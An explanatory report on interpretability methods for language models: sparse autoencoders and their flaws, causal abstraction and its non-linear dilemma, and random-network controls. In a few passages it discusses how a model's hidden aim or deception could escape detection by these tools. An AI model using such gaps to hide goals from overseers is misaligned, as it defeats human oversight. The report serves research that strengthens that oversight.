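If a network stores its features in overlapping directions, most of those directions will not line up with any neuron, so researchers have to find them first. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. This report calls the entries in the dictionary units. Many papers call them features, which assumes that each one matches something the network represents. Researchers have found many readable units, but have had much more trouble showing that these units match what the network represents.

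### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and gives every unit a strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector of weights and bᵢ is a learned constant. A negative bᵢ acts as a threshold, so most units can have a strength of zero. The decoder gives each unit a fixed direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

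x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers, usually over billions of activations, to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes active units in proportion to their strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more units than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly with meaningless units. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

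Suppose the activation is (2, 0.1) and the dictionary has three units: French text with direction (1, 0), questions with direction (0, 1), and computer code with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Each eᵢ equals its unit's direction, each bᵢ is −0.2, and c is zero. The dot products of the activation with the three directions are 2, 0.1 and −1.28. Subtracting 0.2 from each and applying ReLU gives strengths of 1.8, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is (1.8, 0). The table compares this result with two alternatives when λ is 0.4.

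| Strengths (French, question, code) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.1, 0 | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The perfect reconstruction has the highest loss. The autoencoder gets a lower loss by dropping the faint trace of a question, which shortens the description, and by understating how French the activation is, which distorts the reconstruction. Newer designs avoid this distortion. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

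Stronger methods for finding such sums exist, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose a weak one, an autoencoder, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They worried that a more powerful method might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot detect. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the network could plausibly detect whatever the encoder can.

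The units come without labels, so researchers label them as they do neurons, by having a language model describe the passages that activate each one most. They then use ablation and steering to check whether each unit affects the model's behaviour as its label suggests.

A transcoder has the same two layers, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, so its units describe a step of computation instead of a state. A unit fires when eᵢ detects something in the input, and then adds dᵢ to the output. The direct effect of one unit on a unit in a later layer is its strength times the dot product of its dᵢ with the later unit's eⱼ. This dot product is the same for every input, which makes circuits much easier to trace. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) similarly trains units to predict the next layer's sparse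 units, on the grounds that units trained only to reconstruct need not be useful for steering. But a transcoder could still compute the right output differently from the layer it imitates, like the program that looks up sums in a table. It also depends on sparsity, so the problems that sparsity causes for autoencoders should affect it too.

### From 4,096 units to 34 million

Instead of training a second network, one could train the first so that each neuron responds to one kind of thing. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, because mixing them can improve prediction. Suppose four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only A, the network can predict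 the next word with certainty in A but must otherwise divide its probability among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron detects A or B, the network always divides its probability between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An autoencoder minimises squared error instead of the error in predicting words, so it need not favour mixed units.

Bricken and colleagues then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from their one-layer network, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units, and studied one with 4,096 units most closely. Human raters strongly favoured the learned directions over neurons. The researchers also asked a language model to judge from a unit's label which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for the autoencoder's units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

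One unit responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron did anything similar, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic. A second network, trained from a different random starting point, yielded a unit whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first unit. In several examples, the first unit was inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-", and another Arabic unit was active instead.

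Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many units in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

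| Units in dictionary | Dead | Live units | Units for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The best-known unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this unit at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another unit responded to errors in code, including division by zero and the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it down made it continue as if a faulty program had run properly. Turning up a third unit, which responds to functions that add, made the model output 3 as the result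 of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

These are strong results because the labels came from what made the units fire, while the steering tested what the units cause. In a random sample of units, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the autoencoder was not just rediscovering neurons. But Templeton and colleagues chose the steering examples for their clarity, and they say they lack rigorous ways to tell whether the units faithfully capture the model's computation. They also found units for deception and power-seeking, and warn that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

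### Units that split and units with holes

The eleven San Francisco units are an example of feature splitting, in which a broad unit in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. In the one-layer network, Bricken and colleagues found one unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in the dictionary of 512 units and three in the dictionary of 4,096. A larger dictionary had over a hundred units that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Bricken and colleagues interpret a small dictionary as a summary of a large one. If they are right, splitting is harmless, because a reader can choose the level of detail.

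Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a worse version of the problem. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, had a unit that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A separate unit for the word "short" encoded its first letter instead. They call this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and w of length 1, so the activation for the word "short" is s + w. Two separate units would each need a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing along s + w reconstructs the activation just as well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the merged unit, and the S unit must stay inactive on "short" because otherwise the reconstruction would count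 s twice. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy network with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, its unit absorbed the second feature.

They also checked that the original model depends on the absorbed part. The "short" unit points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main S unit does, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds about as much of that direction. Switching the unit off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but switching it off after removing the S part of its direction had no significant effect.

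Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. It matters most for oversight, because a unit labelled "deception" could respond to nearly every example a reader looks at and still not respond to a specific kind of deception that has its own unit. Reading the passages that activate the "deception" unit would not reveal this gap, because the missed cases are not among them.

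### Whether the units belong to the network

If an autoencoder uncovers units that the network has, repeating the training should uncover them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers they started from. They paired the units of two runs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) and its two decoder vectors did too. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of 32,768 units were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,072 were.

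Many of the unmatched units were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical run appeared in none of the others. The overlap depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Older autoencoders, which use the penalty from the example above, have more units in common across runs than TopK ones do, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% agreement.

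Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across runs. This is evidence against the possibility that a true list of features exists but is much longer than these dictionaries, with each run finding a different part of it, because larger dictionaries would then cover more of the list and should agree more. The evidence isn't decisive, because larger dictionaries also contain rarer units, which are harder to learn reliably from the same amount of data, and longer training did increase agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extra data helps less and less, and that autoencoders can behave alike without having reproducible features.

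Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested two other expected properties of a network's real units: that the list is complete and that its entries do not break into smaller parts. They first added units from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. A unit that improved the reconstruction carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 units in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in a smaller one, including a unit for the phrase "make sure". So small dictionaries omit some of what large ones contain, whereas the map comparison suggests that they only summarise it.

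They then trained an autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's units. It described 49,152 units with a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four parts per unit. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete. But it is good evidence that many units in large dictionaries are combinations of parts, which training favours for the same reason that it favours absorption.

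Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct, and recommend trying several for each task. Paulo and Belrose likewise describe a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the space of activations. A useful unit is a legitimate description even if it isn't the only correct one. But the lack of a single correct dictionary is a problem for anyone who wants to list every feature in a model and check each for danger.

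### What stays unexplained

An autoencoder also leaves an error, the part of each activation that its units do not reproduce. Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations of their one-layer network with the reconstructions and kept 79% of what the MLP contributed to predicting text. Their largest autoencoder, with 131,072 units, kept 94.5%. Adding units reduces this error only slowly. When Leask and colleagues went from 768 units to 98,304 in their GPT-2 autoencoders, a 128-fold increase, the squared error fell by 58%, or about 12% for each doubling.

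The dictionaries probably miss some rare knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the dictionary of 34 million units had units for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own unit when it appears roughly once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live units. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion live units for an even chance. A combination of broader units may still represent such a concept, just as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

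In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah compared the rare features that autoencoders miss to dark matter. An autoencoder with 13 million live units had units for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so Claude may have over a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found. This rough estimate assumes that each fact has its own feature, but Claude could instead represent some facts by combining features.

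### Comparisons with simpler methods

If dictionaries capture the concepts a model uses, they should make practical tasks easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. They compared ordinary probes, trained on the full activations of Gemma 2 9B, with probes that could use only the 16 or 128 autoencoder units that best separated the two classes.

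They asked whether a researcher who already has five standard methods would gain from adding the autoencoder's probes. For each task, the researcher picks whichever method does best on validation data, and the score comes from separate test data. The autoencoder's probe won the selection in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average test score. This comparison gave the standard methods plenty of examples, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried conditions in which knowing the right concepts should help:

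- **Few examples.** They cut the training data to as few as two examples. Adding the autoencoder's probes brought no average gain.
- **Unbalanced classes.** One class made up as little as 5% of the data. There was again no average gain.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. The autoencoder's probes did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression.
- **Changed text.** They tested the probes on text that differed from the training data, for example in another language. Ordinary logistic regression generalised better.

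Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar negative results in March 2025 on a task more relevant to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompts absent from its training data. A probe using about 20 autoencoder units did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

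*AxBench* (2025) compared methods for steering two Gemma models and for detecting concepts in them. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. One of the best methods for detecting a concept was the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it, which takes a few lines of code to compute. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

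*AxBench* tested the units together with their published labels, and a bad label can make a good unit look useless. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose and labelled the units differently, and its autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. So part of the autoencoders' poor performance in *AxBench* came from the labels. But prompting beat fine-tuning in *AxBench*, so matching LoRA doesn't make autoencoders the best tool for steering.

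Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of four parts of speech, they identified the 80 entries of a model's hidden vectors that were most active on average. About 38% of these were common to all four, compared with about 18% for an autoencoder's units. They also tried to remove one concept from a model without harming others. Using the autoencoder worked better in 38 of 40 comparisons when they partly suppressed units according to how typical their activity was of the concept, but in only 19 of 40 when they switched units off completely. Hidden-vector entries are an easier baseline to beat than MLP neurons because, unlike those neurons, they have no special reason to mean anything.

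### When the coffee unit fires on coffins

Most people who use a dictionary see only the labels, so a wrong label matters even if the unit is sound. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the main demonstrations from *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B with published autoencoders, and the basic results held up. One unit responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and increasing its activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

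Other units did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", and when the researchers turned it down, the model described a funeral using "casket" instead. A unit labelled as about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". These units responded to the letter sequences "coff" and "mor", which are easy to describe but are not what the labels describe. A unit supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens, which is harder to interpret.

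Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee units from a single layer. They chose ten terms to match each unit's label, such as "Cold brew" for one about drinks and "Coffeehouse playlist" for one about café culture. The matching unit responded most strongly to its own terms in only two of the five cases. Across the 32 layers, three units had the same label but different effects when steered. The effect of steering also depended on its strength. Turning up a tennis unit a little changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and its output was about tennis only when they turned the unit up further.

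These hand-picked examples do not show how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use the method for safety. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suggests a more systematic cause. A label based on the passages that activate a unit describes when the unit fires, which may differ from the effect it has. Turning up units labelled as disclaimers about being an AI gave Qwen, an open Chinese model, a contemplative voice and made Gemma speak as "we". In another test, suppressing any one of three units left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced the model's answers to placeholder text, an effect that testing one unit at a time would have missed.

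### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of autoencoders can accept most of these results. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that the negative findings concern concepts that the researcher could already name. A probe is the better choice for detecting French text, because researchers can collect examples of it, but a dictionary is useful when they don't know what to collect. For example, few people would have thought to look for the code-error unit, which groups misspelt variables with division by zero but not with misspelt English.

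Most of the defects matter less for this purpose. A unit that appears in only one run can still point to a real pattern, and a researcher who finds a unit that misses some instances of its concept can gather examples of the concept and train a probe that catches them. Wrong labels are a bigger problem, but the same follow-up would expose them.

It is less clear whether autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues made discoveries of this kind with them, finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets, but then got similar results with simple methods and no autoencoder. A fair test would hide an unexpected property in a model and compare how often people find it with an autoencoder and with simpler tools, given the same time.

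Finding a unit for a hidden aim would give an overseer reason to investigate, but not finding one would offer little reassurance, even if the dictionary were excellent for discovery. The aim could be too rare for the dictionary to capture, absorbed into other units, or part of the reconstruction error.

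## How can one tell a representation that is there from one the method supplies?

A search can also go wrong in the opposite way, by reporting a representation that the network does not contain. If the decoder is unrestricted, a researcher can produce this error on purpose. Suppose each pair of two-digit numbers puts an addition network into a different internal state. The researcher can then write a table that lists each of the 8,100 states next to the carry for its pair. The table gives the carry perfectly, even if the network looks up its answers and never computes a carry. A similar table would work just as well on photographs of the sums.

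The problem is older than neural network interpretability. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace it to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Both argued that implementation becomes trivial if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping links its states to the computation's states. A common reply, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between states.

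### Swapping internal values

Causal abstraction makes that reply precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another.

Suppose an algorithm adds two-digit numbers by computing a carry. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the algorithm outputs 81. To run the same test on a network, a researcher processes both sums, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first, and lets the network finish. The network passes if it also outputs 81. Interchange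 intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

The researcher first has to find the part of the activation to swap, and it rarely consists of a few neurons. A method called distributed alignment search learns an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses an activation h in new coordinates. The swap then takes place in those coordinates:

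h′ = φ⁻¹(the first k coordinates of φ(h₂), the remaining coordinates of φ(h₁))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two inputs. Training adjusts φ to make as many swaps as possible give the right answer. If φ is a rotation and k is 1, training searches for a single direction.

The method has had successes. In one task, a small network is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and others found no set of neurons that held the intermediate results, but they found those results after rotating one layer.

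### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
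2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activation identifies the input, φ can calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated from it. Because some activation leads to each output, φ⁻¹ can choose one that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The map therefore does the algorithm's calculations, while the network only passes along the input and produces the output.

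Such a map would need perfect knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. They used reversible neural networks as maps to test whether training could find anything similar. On the matching task, linear maps had worked less well in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The non-linear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained copy of the network, in a task with only two possible answers.

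The language models had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", and the proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. The Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

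Linear maps gave more plausible results. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. These maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

In a further test, swaps made with the non-linear maps mostly failed when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that had found a variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names.

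### Choosing a limit on the decoder

The claim that a network contains a given representation therefore means little until somebody specifies which decoders are allowed. Geiger and colleagues define implementation so that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. The difficulty is then choosing the class, and there are several ways to justify a choice.

The best argument for linear decoders is that they find only what the next layer could detect in one step. For much the same reason, Bricken and colleagues chose a weak method to find units. The argument is not conclusive, because several layers together can decode more complicated representations. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained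 large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some models have features that need several dimensions, such as circular ones.

Another limit is on how much the method can amplify a signal. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Suppose French and English texts differ by 0.001 along some direction. A probe with very large weights could magnify that difference into a confident answer, but a map under this limit could not. The rule excludes faint traces that the rest of the network might never use, but also faint signals that a later layer does amplify.

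A third approach allows complex probes but penalizes their complexity. Researchers have proposed plotting accuracy against the size of the probe, or counting the length of the probe's description against it. As Sutter and colleagues point out, they never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Even so, counting the decoder's length fits the idea that an explanation should be short. If the decoder is longer than the algorithm it supposedly finds, the algorithm probably comes from the decoder rather than the network.

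### How a linear map can be fooled

Linear decoders can also supply a representation that the network does not contain. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions into one apparent variable. One direction separates the inputs but plays no part in the behaviour, while the other changes the output but does not separate the inputs.

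A simplified version of their addition example has two coordinates. The first, c, is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it does not, and the rest of the network ignores it. The second, t, is normally 0. Raising it to 2 adds ten to the answer, and lowering it to −2 subtracts ten. Now define new coordinates

z₁ = c and z₂ = t − c

and swap z₁ between two sums. For 27 + 64, c = 1 and t = 0, so z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. Taking z₁ = −1 from 18 + 11 and converting back gives t = z₂ + z₁ = −2, and the answer drops from 91 to 81. The reverse swap raises 29 to 39, and swaps between two sums with the same carry change nothing. Every swap agrees with the carry algorithm, yet the network never uses c.

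In the example, a rotation could not do this because it would move t by at most 1, half of what the swap needs. This matches the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations, but the swaps worked well once Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a small linear step that acts on only two coordinates. They also prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

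Removing the plane from the activations tested whether the model needed it. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Since 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits produce a carry, removing a representation of the carry that the model relied on should have lowered accuracy far more. This is strong evidence that the model did not rely on the plane, though not proof, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one.

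They also looked for a rule that no language model should follow, in which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one, and the map found it in Pythia 1B. Nobody would propose that rule, so the result matters more for plausible rules like the carry, where the swap test doesn't show whether the map supplied the rule.

### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks, where researchers can easily build a similar control by randomising a network's weights, rerunning the whole analysis, and checking whether it still finds something.

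The comparison takes the form of a significance test. If B random networks go through the same analysis and m of them score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the real one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper ran this test on three probing experiments, with 100 randomised networks in each:

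| Property | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | every layer far better | no layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | better | only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M | far better | final layers clearly better |

The first result is possible because a random network still gives every word its own arbitrary vector. The average of these vectors over a review roughly records which words it contains, so the probe can learn from labelled examples that "awful" suggests a negative review. The probe's information about sentiment comes from those labels, not from the network.

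The third result shows how much the choice of control matters. The random networks in that test kept the trained word vectors, and only their later layers were random. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so training them improved the result, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

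Probes can succeed on meaningless labels. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 examples, unless the examples are specially arranged. Testing on new examples usually exposes such a fit, but not if the labels depend on something the activations carry. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word receives an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A flexible probe can memorise these labels and then get them right in new sentences. Nobody would say that the network represents them, so a probe's accuracy on a real property is stronger evidence of a representation when it is well above its accuracy on a control task.

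Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 units chosen at random, then used the labels to judge whether the words marked in a passage were those where the unit was active. In the largest model, the scores on this task for trained and random networks overlapped across layers. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

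### Whether a random network is really empty

Heap and colleagues partly defend the autoencoders. Text is already a sparse mixture, since any passage uses only a few of the many possible words and topics. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still recover z. In toy experiments, a random network with a non-linear step even seemed to make its inputs sparser.

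On this view, the units in a random network describe real structure that the network passes along from its input, but they are not evidence of what the network learned. A unit that fires on the word "bomb" could exist in a network that has never been trained, so finding one doesn't show whether the model reasons about bombs.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Units from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Single-token units are easy to label, which probably explains much of the similarity in scores. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, found higher label scores for a trained one-layer network than for a random one. Autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure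 from trained chess-playing networks than from untrained ones.

The random-network results show that a high average label score is poor evidence of learned computation, but they do not show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

### Several explanations for one network

Random controls cannot settle every case, because a trained network can also fit several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

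The researchers first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logical operations, more than 45,000 in total. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

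As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four operations. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits.

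Redundancy is one reason an incomplete circuit can look complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either node reproduces the output when the other is switched off, so a circuit containing only A or only B looks perfect. Preferring the simplest circuit does not help, because the two are equally simple. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in both cases.

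Some researchers see no problem in having many explanations, as long as each allows useful predictions. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and predict the same results. This argument is good when the explanations agree wherever they will be used. It is much weaker for oversight, where an explanation has to hold in untested situations, because two explanations that agree on every familiar input may differ on an important unfamiliar one. When the evidence fits several explanations, researchers should report all of them as possibilities.

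### Tests for a claimed representation

No single test rules out every false positive, but a claim that passes all of the following is much harder to explain away.

1. Random baselines. Researchers should run the complete method on randomised networks and on shuffled labels, and report the result next to the real one. They should also say what they randomised, because keeping the trained word vectors asks what the layers add, while randomising everything asks whether training mattered at all. For a method applied to a finished model, this requires no retraining.
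2. Prediction on unseen inputs. The new inputs should differ in ways that ought not to matter, as the new names did for the name-order maps. Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions are a good model, since they include writing new text that should activate the neuron.
3. Intervention. Putting the representation in should produce the behaviour, and taking it out should damage it. The false carry passed the first half of this test and failed the second. Even a successful intervention supports a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusing harmful requests. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, the experiment shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the effect will hold against a new way of bypassing its safeguards.
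4. Agreement across methods. A representation that appears in only one run of a sparse autoencoder, as many units do, is a weaker find than one that several methods recover. The methods have to be able to disagree, however. A probe and an alignment map trained on the same carry labels could both latch onto information that the network never uses. It would be more convincing if a method that had seen no labels found the same direction.
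5. Limited decoder complexity. Researchers should choose the class of decoders before the search and show how the result changes as the decoder grows. They should also give the decoder algorithms that the network should not contain. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did this by linking the carry to changes other than ten, and their linear map could fit those too. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further restrictions, such as assigning each part of the system to only one variable and intervening on several variables at once, but acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated map may still get through.

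## Can the network's computation be written down, as well as its states?

Even a well-tested representation describes only a state of the network. A swap experiment can show that an activation holds the carry of a sum, but not how the network computed the carry or what later layers do with it. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts, and notes that reading them does not immediately explain the computation behind them. Simon and colleagues see complexity, rather than opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning, and complexity is also the main obstacle to writing a computation down. It is hard to find a description that is much shorter than the weights but still follows the network's own steps.

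### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

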